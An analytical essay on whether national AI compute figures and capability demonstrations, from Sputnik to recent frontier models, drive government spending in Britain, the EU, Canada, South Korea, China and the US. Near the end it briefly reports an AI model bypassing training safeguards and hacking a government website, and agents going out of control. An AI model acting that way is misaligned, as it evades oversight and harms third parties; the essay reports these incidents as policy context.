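By 2021 China had built at least two exascale machines, but neither appeared on the TOP500. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, said in 2022 that he had received no test results for them, according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*. In the same newspaper's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, a Chinese scientist said that his country's institutions had "halted indefinitely" their reports to the list because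 of worsening relations with the United States. The Standard dates the end of Chinese submissions to 2023, perhaps because some smaller machines kept appearing for a while.

Tom's Hardware reports that Dongarra's Chinese colleagues told him they were not permitted to submit. According to Asia Financial, he said Beijing feared that boasting about its machines would bring tougher American measures.

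The sequence of events made this fear reasonable. Tianhe-2 took first place in 2013, and the United States barred Intel from supplying chips for it in 2015. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* reports that the United States blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputing centres in 2021. ITPro's *US limits exports to Chinese supercomputing entities* reports that the American commerce secretary called supercomputers vital for developing nuclear and hypersonic weapons. But the United States did not need the TOP500 to learn about Tianhe-2, since an American company was selling China the chips. Keeping quiet also did not protect China from further controls, as the United States imposed much broader limits on advanced chips in October 2022.

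Export controls may also have left China with fewer machines to report, which Tom's Hardware gives as part of the explanation. This could account for some of the fall in Chinese entries, but not for the absence of exascale machines that China had already built.

In the model by Debs and Monteiro, a state that expects its rival to detect and punish a build-up has a reason not to build. China kept building supercomputers but stopped disclosing them, which it could do because entry to the TOP500 was voluntary and nobody inspected the laboratories.

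American funding stayed roughly on plan after the Chinese figures stopped, without a jump for fear of hidden machines or a cut for lack of a visible rival. The Department of Energy chose suppliers for its first three exascale machines in 2019, before there were any Chinese exascale results to withhold. The Office of Science's computing programme then received between $1.0 billion and $1.1 billion in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024.

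This case is a weak test of how secrecy affects spending. Chinese scientists described work on one of the exascale machines in published papers, and Dongarra said publicly that China had computers faster than the leading American machines. American officials therefore knew roughly what China had, even without a Linpack score. They also had contracts to honour and would have needed several years to change course.

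China returned to the list in June 2026 with LineShine, which runs on Chinese processors and uses none of the specialised chips that the United States restricts. The state-owned Global Times' *China's supercomputer returns to top of global ranking* (2026) quotes an analyst who attributed China's earlier restraint to sanctions and caution about disclosure. An American analyst told The Standard that he was surprised by China's wish for recognition, but not by the machine's speed. No other large Chinese system appeared on the November list, according to TOP500 (2026), so China was still choosing what to reveal.

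A country that no longer depends on imported parts has less to lose by publishing, but other countries may still react. Clark's *China takes supercomputer crown from US for first time since 2017* quotes a call for stronger American controls on ordinary processors, which LineShine had shown could replace the restricted chips. It is too early to see an effect on American budgets. The Department of Energy had already announced a successor to Frontier in October 2025, so that machine cannot be a response to LineShine.

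### When the World Bank ranked governments

Researchers have studied the effect of country rankings more closely outside computing. From the early 2000s, the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index compared countries on how easily companies could complete tasks such as registering, obtaining permits and paying taxes. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2020), in *The Power of Ranking*, used media coverage and records of regulatory reform to test whether governments responded. They found that public ranking led to changes in regulation, and that some governments reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to improve their position.

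To find the reasons, Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment with American portfolio managers to test whether the rankings affected investors' opinions, and studied India's campaign over several years to rise in the index. Indian politicians thought a better position would help them with voters and investors and would put individual departments' reputations at stake.

Governments could raise their scores on the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index without improving business conditions. *Manipulation of the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business Index* (Shmulyan, 2021) reports that Vladimir Putin ordered his government in 2012 to raise Russia's position, which then rose dramatically while other indicators of business conditions worsened. A later study found that the index had not boosted economic growth, according to *World Bank's Doing Business index did not boost growth, says new study*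 (African Business, 2023). The study suggested that governments may have concentrated on what the World Bank measured, and noted that the index's 2020 edition ranked Rwanda above the Netherlands.

The World Bank cancelled its Doing Business index in September 2021 after an investigation found that its staff had altered data for several countries, including China. The investigators reported that staff had acted under pressure from senior managers while the bank was seeking China's support for a capital increase. A body that published AI compute totals could face similar pressure if it relied on money or data from the countries it ranked.

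The finding that rankings change regulation does not carry over easily to public spending on computing. A government can often change a rule at little cost, while a leading supercomputer costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments could also expect a higher rank in the World Bank's index to attract foreign investors, who have less reason to care about a country's position on the TOP500. And the World Bank gathered its own data, so a country could not withdraw when its results became inconvenient.

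The gaming of the TOP500 is a useful precedent for national compute totals. The list's compilers can disqualify a machine built mainly to score well on the Linpack benchmark, but nobody could disqualify a country for buying chips that raise its total in H100-equivalents. That unit counts peak arithmetic speed, so a government that wanted a higher rank could buy chips with high peak speeds and spend less on the memory, networks and staff that make them useful.

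## National compute figures in government AI spending decisions

In March 2023 an expert panel told the British government that the country had 1.3 percent of the world's computing capacity, and the chancellor promised £900 million for new machines the same month. A new government shelved most of the plans in August 2024, then revived them in 2025. Britain is a good place to study whether national compute figures influence budgets, because its share stayed low while its spending plans changed. The European Union, Canada, South Korea and China have also announced large programmes, and officials or campaigners in each had figures to cite.

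### Britain's 1.3 percent

The British figure comes from the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). Zoubin Ghahramani, who led the review, was a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, and his panel included executives from the consultancy Accenture and the trade body techUK. They reported that Britain ranked tenth in the world in computing power and that the leading American machine, Frontier, was 56 times as powerful as Britain's most powerful public machine, ARCHER2. In 2005, only the United States had more computing power than Britain and Japan.

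The 1.3 percent figure appears to be Britain's share of the TOP500, so it left out most of the chips that companies used for AI. The one-exaflop machine that the panel recommended would have raised that share to about 18 percent, because all the machines on the list totalled about 4.9 exaflops in November 2022. On AI specifically, the panel noted that Britain had no dedicated public machine, while Canada paid for hundreds of top chips at each of its three national AI institutes.

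The review's findings should not have surprised ministers. In 2021 the UK Government's science office had reported that Britain's share of high-performance computing was 2.0 percent in 2019, down three-fifths in five years. Researchers had also begun the business case for an exascale machine before the review, in March 2019, and finished a first draft that August.

The £900 million commitment came out alongside the review, according to techUK's *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published*, so the chancellor could have seen the 1.3 percent figure before he decided, and it may have influenced the timing or the amount. But Ghahramani's panel gave him two other reasons to spend. One official analysis predicted that £466 million of spending on scientific computing would bring £3 billion to £9.1 billion in benefits, and British researchers were about to lose direct access to new European machines.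 He could have justified the money on either ground without knowing how Britain ranked.

### Cancellation and return

In August 2024 the UK's new Labour government shelved £800 million for an exascale machine in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a pool of public AI computers, according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for its machine. The government kept a further £300 million for the AI Research Resource because that money was already in place, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*.

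Officials said the previous government had never put the £1.3 billion in the science department's budget. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). He had an interest in blaming his predecessors, and the Conservatives replied that the department had been on course to underspend. But if Kyle was right, Britain's low share of compute had helped to produce an unfunded announcement. A researcher who tracked announcements would then record a rise and a fall in spending, though neither appeared in the accounts.

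The government blamed the withdrawal on "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments" across all departments, and did not claim that Britain had caught up. Because the compute gap persisted throughout, it can't explain why ministers promised the money, withdrew it and then promised it again. A change of government and the state of the public finances explain the withdrawal much better. The gap may still have made the project harder to abandon, because supporters could cite it under any government. Sue Daley of techUK, who had sat on Ghahramani's panel, told the BBC that without new proposals Britain would lose out to its peers. When ministers restored the money, techUK's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) welcomed the decision and recalled the organisation's long campaign for an exascale machine.

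Kyle himself restored the funding in the UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), promising up to £2 billion by 2030, including up to £750 million for Edinburgh and more than £1 billion for the AI Research Resource. One reason he gave was that the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates had each committed billions to public compute. He was comparing planned spending, which is easier for governments to copy than existing compute. He also warned that most of Britain's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. Britain would have needed to replace them whatever other countries had.

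Britain's share of world compute does not seem to have determined the size of the programme. Kyle planned to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, from 21 to 420 exaflops of AI computing. The world's stock of AI compute recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate it would grow about 119-fold in five years, leaving the AI Research Resource with a sixth of its original share. Kyle may have expected slower growth, or counted on private data centres to supply the rest.

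### The AI Hardware Plan

In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2026), said that five companies controlled 70 percent of the world's AI compute, up from around 60 percent a year earlier. She named no source, but Epoch AI has published similar estimates for the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle: 63 percent in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. By these estimates, the increase took nearly two years rather than one. Kendall's lower figure may come from an earlier Epoch summary, which gave about 60 percent for the start of 2024.

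Kendall announced the AI Hardware Plan in the same speech, on 28 April, and published it on 8 June. The next day, *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* gave two reasons for backing British AI companies: to keep more of the economic benefits of AI in Britain, and to gain more national control over a technology whose compute few companies controlled.

Of the British decisions, this one best fits the idea that a compute figure influences spending. The estimate was recent, and a minister cited it six weeks before publishing the plan. However, it measures how concentrated ownership is, not how much compute Britain has, so the five companies' share would be the same even if they kept every chip in Britain.

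Some of the £1.1 billion also repeated or extended earlier commitments, as the UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) and DSIT's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, a press release from the technology department, make clear:

| Part of the plan | Amount | Earlier commitments |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer | £750 million | Ministers had already promised the AI Research Resource, which will run it, over £1 billion by 2030, and had announced £100 million for buying new types of chip |
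| Chip research and testing | £120 million | At least £20 million expands a laboratory that already had £50 million |
| Skills | £80 million | About £35 million was not new |
| Investment fund for hardware companies | up to £150 million | None stated |

The supercomputer plan may therefore be a more detailed version of the 2025 programme. The supercomputer is separate from the £750 million Edinburgh machine, for which the government had still not invited bids.

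Britain's supercomputer plan makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to raise the national compute total. Kendall set aside £400 million of the supercomputer's budget for specialised chips, some of them from start-ups, and the machine will not begin work until 2030, according to Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026). A government concerned mainly about its compute total would probably have bought proven chips as soon as it could. Kendall calculated that 5 percent of the future market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, also presented the strategy as help for British start-ups, as Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) reports.

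### The Budget of October 2026

Starmer's government had left office by autumn 2026. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the new chancellor, John Healey, announced more than £700 million for AI in his first Budget on 28 October. Britain's compute gap had not closed, and ministers still worried about dependence. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country must not rely entirely on technology built overseas.

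Even so, very little of the money was for compute. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts more than £415 million for security, including a biosecurity laboratory, cyber defences and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Another £140 million supports British AI companies and government purchases from them. The main hardware item was a chip design academy costing £18 million to £20 million. That spring, Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that AI could find unknown flaws in software. Worry about what such systems can do seems more likely to have influenced this Budget than any estimate of compute.

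Industry groups had asked for more compute. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the trade body UKAI warned before the Budget that Britain risked "becoming a vassal state" and called for investment in domestic computing. techUK had more success with other requests, and said it had asked for the extra money for both the AI Security Institute and government purchases of new technology. Officials evidently did not give the industry everything it wanted, though this doesn't prove that techUK's lobbying caused either decision.

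The campaign continued after the Budget. On 5 November, Sherman (2026), who works for a company that sells compute, argued in *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* that Britain needed its own compute, citing Oxford counts of American and Chinese data centres. Six days later, the government announced an investment in the chip designer Fractile (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). The money came through the state's AI fund and the British Business Bank, both of which Kendall had assigned to this purpose in June.

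### The European Union

Supporters of European investment often say that the EU has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, but the Union's largest such programme began before the best-known estimate of national shares came out. In February 2025 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. On 9 April the Commission set out plans for up to five of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* appeared about two weeks later and estimated that the United States had three-quarters of the combined performance of known large AI clusters and China had 15 percent.

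The Commission argued that Europe trailed the United States and China in data centre capacity, and proposed to at least triple that capacity within five to seven years. Officials could have made a more favourable comparison in scientific computing, where European-funded machines in Finland and Italy ranked third and fourth in the TOP500 in November 2022, according to the British review.

Other events better explain the timing. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to some EU members, including Poland, although the Trump administration dropped it in May. Also in January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, an American data centre project they valued at $500 billion, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Von der Leyen could also build on an existing programme through which European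 governments had jointly funded supercomputers for years and expected to have invested €10 billion by 2027.

The gigafactories would add little to Europe's share of the world's AI compute. The five sites would hold 500,000 chips in total. If each chip equalled 2.5 H100s, that would be 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or about 8 percent of the world's stock at the start of 2026. After two more years of growth at the recent rate, the same chips would make up about 1 percent of the stock.

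Public money would cover only about a third of the capital cost, with companies paying the rest. By June 2025, bidders had submitted 76 expressions of interest covering sites in 16 member states. A government that hopes to host one of the five sites has a reason to support the programme regardless of Europe's share of world compute.

### Canada and South Korea

Canadian campaigners compared their country with the rest of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. In the early 2020s, Canada had the least computing power of the seven on the TOP500 supercomputer list, with roughly half as much as Britain. Canadians could therefore truthfully tell their ministers that Canada was behind Britain, while Ghahramani's panel was telling British ministers that Canada had better public provision for AI.

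In April 2024 the Canadian government committed C$2 billion over five years to AI compute. In June, with the amount already set, it opened a public consultation on what the country needed, and in December it published its strategy. The strategy allocated up to C$1 billion to public machines, up to C$700 million to encourage commercial data centres and up to C$300 million to help companies pay for computing time. The G7 comparison may have helped to win the commitment, though Canada's AI companies and research institutes had also lobbied for support. Ministers could not have used the comparison to decide how to divide the money. One of the first large awards, of up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, a Toronto AI model developer that planned to use a Canadian data centre run by the American company CoreWeave.

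In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government announced C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure. About C$126 million of this was new, and the other C$800 million was already in its financial plans.

The South Korean debate used a count of chips, and a widely circulated figure put the country's total in 2023 at about 2,000 H100s. Microsoft and Meta were each thought to have bought about 150,000 that year. In February 2025 the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, promised to obtain 10,000 advanced chips within the year, and a supplementary budget soon provided about 1.5 trillion won ($1 billion) to buy them. Lee Jae-myung, who won the presidential election that June, promised to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. His first full budget roughly tripled AI spending to about 10 trillion won.

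The low chip count may have influenced how the South Korean government defined the problem, since ministers also set their targets in numbers of chips. The count was misleading because it covered only one model of chip. By October 2025, Korean reports estimated that the country had about 65,000 Nvidia AI chips. That month Nvidia agreed to supply 260,000 more, up to 50,000 of them for the government and the rest for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai.

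South Korea also had commercial reasons to invest. Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory that AI chips need, so a growing AI industry benefits two of the country's largest companies. Parties also competed over AI promises in the early election that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's impeachment and removal. DeepSeek had appeared only weeks before Choi's announcement. The count of 2,000 was therefore probably at most one of several reasons for the decision.

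### China's targets

China publishes targets for national computing power, so its officials have a direct reason to increase the total. In October 2023 the industry ministry and five other agencies set a goal of more than 300 exaflops by 2025, up from roughly 200, with AI computing making up 35 percent. These totals cover all computing and are not comparable with the ministry's later figure of 1,882 exaflops for AI.

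A target of this kind can lead to underused data centres. Local governments and state-owned companies in China built quickly, and the press reported in 2025 that many new centres were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. Beijing then began planning a network to help owners sell the surplus. The target may have encouraged local governments to build, but cheap land and electricity, subsidies and the hope of attracting AI companies would have done so too.

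*China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a plan that was still being drafted in June 2026. The grid would use Chinese chips for 80 percent of its computing hardware and could be ready in 2028, though Chinese factories may not be able to make enough chips by then. The $295 billion is about three times the size of China's main state chip fund, but the five largest American spenders would spend that much in less than four months at their recent rate. Part of the money might come from state-owned companies, which would make public and private spending harder to tell apart.

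The plan could be a response to American compute. Chinese officials know the United States is ahead, and Kendall told her London audience that China had poured billions into semiconductors "to catch up". But Chinese officials could have learned little from a published American total, because American technology companies report their capital spending every quarter and a research institute under China's industry ministry has published its own world shares for years. Those shares put China second and much closer to the United States than Epoch AI's estimates do, partly because the institute counted more than AI chips.

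The requirement for Chinese chips suggests that fear of dependence was the stronger motive. Since 2022 the United States has changed its limits on AI chip exports to China several times. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI, including in advanced chips. Later that year, according to press reports, Beijing told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign chips and to remove them from early-stage projects. That instruction would have lowered China's compute total, at least for a time, whereas a government trying above all to match an American figure would have accepted every foreign chip it could get.

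### What allies conclude from the American share

Allied politicians and researchers draw different conclusions from the American share of AI compute, which is roughly three-quarters. Some want independent capacity. Others think catching up is hopeless and would rather negotiate reliable access to American machines, an approach that resembles free-riding in a military alliance.

Kendall argued for some of each. She said that sovereignty did not mean going it alone, and that Britain should become an "indispensable partner" by supplying things other countries need. In the speech that announced the hardware plan, she also reaffirmed Britain's technology agreement with the United States and said that "stronger nations make for better allies". Her choice of figure suited this position because a warning about five companies sounds less hostile to Washington than one about the United States, even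 though all five companies in Epoch's estimate are American.

Events probably do more than market shares to make dependence seem dangerous. Days after Kendall published the hardware plan, Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for all customers worldwide. In *UK Sovereign AI*, Hazell (2026) called the shutdown a warning shot and an argument for British capacity. Hazell works at Bristol's supercomputing centre, which stands to benefit from such arguments, but his point does not depend on compute totals, because a country might host many chips and still lose access to a foreign model that runs on them.

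No allied government appears to have cut its AI budget because American compute was plentiful, though any that did would have had little reason to admit it. Spending was rising almost everywhere, so free-riding could instead mean public programmes that are smaller than they would otherwise have been. In Britain, Kyle's roadmap listed up to £2 billion of public money by 2030 alongside £44 billion that private investors had promised for data centres in the preceding year. He may have judged that companies would build most of what the country needed.

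The new biosecurity laboratory in Healey's Budget was part of a package meant to reduce British dependence on other countries. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice what the government is spending on the laboratory.

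## Public demonstrations of capability, from Sputnik to frontier AI models

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, weighed 84 kilograms and did little except transmit a radio signal. Amateurs around the world picked up the signal on shortwave receivers, and people went outside at dusk to watch the rocket stage that had followed the satellite into orbit. Sputnik proved that a Soviet rocket could reach orbit, and so could probably reach another continent, but it did not reveal how many such rockets the Soviet Union had.

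Specialists can learn quantities from a published total, but a demonstration like Sputnik shows everyone at once that something is possible. Demonstrations matter most to a government that plans for the worst case, because they may prove that a capability its planners had ruled out or expected years later is already possible, and so raise the highest capability they plan against.

### What Eisenhower knew

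The launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957 should not have surprised the White House. The United States and the Soviet Union had both announced in the summer of 1955 that they meant to launch satellites. American intelligence estimated in March 1957 that the Soviet Union could launch one that year and would probably try to be first. That August, the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile.

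Five days after Sputnik's launch, Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". A senior defence official had privately suggested to him that the Soviet Union had done the United States a favour, because Sputnik had crossed other countries without their permission and the Air Force was developing a reconnaissance satellite that would have to do the same.

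Congress and the public were much less prepared. In November the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, six times as heavy, with a dog on board. In December the first American attempt rose about a metre and exploded in front of television cameras. The Soviet leadership seems to have underestimated the effect too. *Pravda* reported the first launch briefly, and it filled the front page only after the foreign reaction became clear. Khrushchev then asked his engineers for another success in time for the anniversary of the revolution, which led to the second Sputnik.

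### What the United States bought

Congress had approved most of the money for the 1958 fiscal year before Sputnik, so the following year's figures give a first indication of its effect:

| | Fiscal 1958 | Fiscal 1959 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA and its predecessor | $117 million | $331 million | +183 percent |
| National Science Foundation | $40 million | $134 million | +235 percent |
| National defence | $46.8 billion | $49.0 billion | +5 percent |

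Some of NASA's increase came from projects that it took over from the armed forces. But spending on civilian science and space still grew far faster than defence spending, even though the fear was of missiles. An advisory panel under Rowan Gaither, which Eisenhower had appointed in spring 1957, reported a month after Sputnik and proposed spending about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. Eisenhower turned down most of this programme. In January 1958 he asked for about $1.3 billion in extra defence money, mainly for missiles, warning systems and protecting bombers. Defence spending fell slightly in 1960.

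A demonstration can help an existing proposal pass, as Sputnik did for federal education funding. Bills for federal aid to schools had failed repeatedly, most recently in July 1957, and a House subcommittee had begun hearings on student scholarships and loans that August. After Sputnik, a Senate committee clerk advised his chairman to present the plan as a defence measure. The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed in September 1958, provided roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans, laboratory equipment and the teaching of science and languages. The law would probably not have passed that year without Sputnik.

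The largest increase followed a later demonstration, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth on 12 April 1961. Eisenhower had declined to fund a Moon landing in December 1960, and in March 1961 Kennedy had given NASA money for larger rockets but none for the Apollo spacecraft. Eight days after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson in a memorandum whether any space programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win". On 25 May he asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing. NASA's budget rose from $964 million in 1961 to $5.1 billion in 1964.

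Kennedy's memorandum is unusually good evidence because he wrote it before the decision and it departs from a position he had taken a month earlier. Gagarin's flight was not the only pressure on him, since the Bay of Pigs invasion failed that same week and he needed a success. The flight gave him little new information, because his staff had expected it and had drafted a statement in advance. He seems to have changed his mind because of the public effect of coming second again.

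### AlphaGo in Seoul and Beijing

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go. Many specialists had expected computers to need another decade to beat top players. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, a Chinese player who was then the world's best, in Wuzhen, China, in a match that Chinese authorities barred from live coverage. Six weeks later the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

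Writers often call AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment, and two professors who had advised the Chinese government were already making much the same comparison to the *New York Times* in 2017. But China's 2017 AI plan refers to the AI strategies of developed countries and does not mention AlphaGo. Chinese officials had studied two reports on AI that the Obama administration published in October 2016. The reports included a figure of about $1.1 billion for unclassified federal AI research in 2015.

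China, too, was already promoting AI before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. AI was among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, and a study by the Chinese Academy of Engineering that fed into the 2017 plan seems to have begun late that year. Four government bodies issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, two months after the match, so work on it had probably begun earlier. AlphaGo probably drew more attention to AI from senior leaders and made the 2017 plan more ambitious. Its effect on spending is impossible to measure, because the plan set targets for the size of the industry (1 trillion yuan by 2030) but gave no total for public spending.

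South Korea's response is easier to trace. Two days after Lee's last game against AlphaGo, the government announced 1 trillion won, about $860 million, for AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late. Officials had reportedly already been preparing a national research institute, so the match may have determined the date and perhaps the amount. Still, Park cited the match when she announced the money, which no Chinese document did.

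### DeepSeek R1 and the pledges of early 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 could solve hard mathematics and programming problems nearly as well as the best American model on sale. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost only about $5.6 million, a figure that excluded research, staff and earlier experiments. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

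The demonstration gave governments reasons to invest either less or more. If a small company could come this close with limited hardware, a country might decide that it needed less compute than it had feared, or that the race was still open and worth entering.

Large European announcements followed R1 within weeks. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, describes the European Commission's €20 billion for AI gigafactories and about €110 billion in investment pledges that President Macron announced around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. R1 was too recent to explain most of these commitments. The Commission included the gigafactories in an economic strategy published on 29 January, which it had planned to publish on the 15th before its president fell ill with pneumonia. The idea therefore probably predates R1, though the €20 billion figure may not.

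The French pledges came mostly from private and foreign investors, who would have needed months to negotiate them. Macron told a television interviewer that they were France's equivalent of Stargate, which OpenAI and its partners had announced the day after R1's release. He was matching an American spending total, adjusted for France's size, rather than responding to a Chinese model. The AI Now Institute also points to a commercial influence, because Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI".

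Officials in Asia mentioned DeepSeek more readily. On 30 January India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, invited proposals for an Indian model and compared India's compute favourably with DeepSeek's, saying that DeepSeek had trained on 2,000 chips while India had 15,000 high-end ones available. But the Indian cabinet had already approved the money, about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion), in March 2024. R1 may have influenced how India spent its budget more than how large the budget was.

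South Korea announced plans for a national AI computing centre, costing about 2 trillion won, two days after R1's release and five days before Nvidia's shares fell. It promised to obtain 10,000 chips within the year in February, when Korean politicians and newspapers were talking of a "DeepSeek shock". R1 plausibly brought forward this part of an existing programme.

Restrictions came faster than any of this money. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app on 30 January, and by the first week of February Taiwan and Australia had banned it from government devices. In April the United States required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. American officials had debated that limit before R1's release, so R1 was at most one reason for it.

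### Mythos and the British response

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work, according to The News International's *White House to give US agencies access to Anthropic AI, report says*. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other software. Few outsiders could check this, which made the demonstration less public than Sputnik or R1. However, the British government's AI Security Institute tested the model and published results that supported the company's claims.

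Two weeks later the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced £90 million for cyber resilience. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026* (Jarvis, 2026), he introduced the funding by describing more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, over twice as many as the year before, and an attack on Jaguar Land Rover. He cited Mythos only after announcing the money. The money was to help smaller businesses and spread basic precautions, which a government would want with or without Mythos.

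Jarvis made a different promise when he discussed Mythos. Britain would build national cyber defences that use AI to find and fix weaknesses faster than people can, and he invited the leading AI companies to help. He did not say how much the government would spend. The National Cyber Security Centre announced a National Cyber Shield the next month, as ITPro reports, and the October Budget gave its first phase £60 million. Of the AI cases, this one comes closest to a complete record of a capability result leading to public spending, because a minister cited the result and promised a new kind of programme in the same speech, and his government funded such a programme six months later. However, Jarvis said that officials were already "laying the groundwork", so some of the planning may have begun before Mythos.

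### What Kendall cited at RUSI

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, gave her speech on sovereign AI at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, three weeks after the Mythos announcement. She named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the week before, in a passage about working with allies on AI security. The commitment that followed was to publish good practice for testing models in July, and it involved no new money.

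She justified the AI Hardware Plan, which she had announced earlier in the speech, mainly by the size of the future chip market. Near the start she also gave something close to a capability total. She said AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, and that by the end of 2027 systems would finish in hours what now takes software engineers weeks. She used that trend to convey urgency, then moved immediately to the five companies that control most of the world's compute. *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release on the speech, supports the case for backing British companies with the compute share.

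The speech gives little reason to think that Mythos changed Britain's commitments to sovereign AI and AI hardware, though the dates alone would suggest a stronger link. The government opened applications to its Sovereign AI Fund on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic's announcement, according to Computer Weekly's *Liz Kendall talks up work with ‘middle power nations’ on sovereign tech*. But ministers had already committed up to £500 million to sovereign AI in 2025, and *UK Government launches new AI growth plan* (Claridge, 2025) reported that they had promised that November to act as "first customer" for British AI hardware. In the speech, the minister used one capability result to argue for testing and security, and compute and market figures to argue for industry.

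### Warnings, rogue agents and the autumn Budget

By October the capability results had become more alarming. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real systems during tests, and it emerged in September that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards in training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. These unplanned demonstrations showed what the systems could do and that their makers could not always stop them.

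On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government took recent warnings from AI companies and their employees extremely seriously. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he said it would legislate wherever necessary. The measures he announced were mostly cheap. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would extend two pilot schemes that had helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in its own systems, examine stronger legal protections and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI.

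On 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Two days later the Treasury published its AI package for the Budget. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, presented the cyber funding as following that week's events, and a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre called those events a stark reminder of the danger. The PHP flaws may have made the package easier to explain, but they can hardly have caused the spending. The Cyber Shield was already five months old, and officials could not have designed and costed a £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities in two days.

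The earlier incidents are a more likely influence. The Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). A finance ministry seems unlikely to have funded such a unit before the summer of 2026. The official explanations are more general. According to the Budget document, risks "increase as AI becomes more capable and widely deployed". In its itemised list of security measures, HM Treasury mentions OpenAI and Anthropic only as donors of credits to the biosecurity laboratory.

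The AI Security Institute received another £120 million. At the time it had almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, which received $10 million a year. If that comparison is between annual budgets, the increase is worth more than two years of the institute's previous funding. techUK counted the AI security and cyber money as new but described the Budget's quantum funding as repackaged. Some of the industrial money was also for security, since one of the contests described in *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* pays firms to develop ways to test AI agents for safety and resilience.

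A capability result seems to have influenced what Britain spent money on more clearly than how much it spent. Britain feared attacks on its own software, whichever country's model found the flaws, and buying more chips would have done little to protect against them. After Sputnik, the United States worried instead that it was falling behind in science, so Congress funded scientists.

### Access, controls and silence in Washington

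The American government first responded to Mythos by trying to use it. A week after the announcement, the White House budget office told departments that it was preparing safeguards so that they could use the model. In May a Pentagon official called it "a watershed moment for all of us", and officials were speeding up the approval of advanced models for government use, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Officials*. Both steps could go ahead within existing budgets.

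The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision on Anthropic's models to a struggle between officials and business leaders with influence over the president. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing office, apparently examined one of the models days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence. Officials could evidently react to a public sense of danger without relying on their own experts' measurements.

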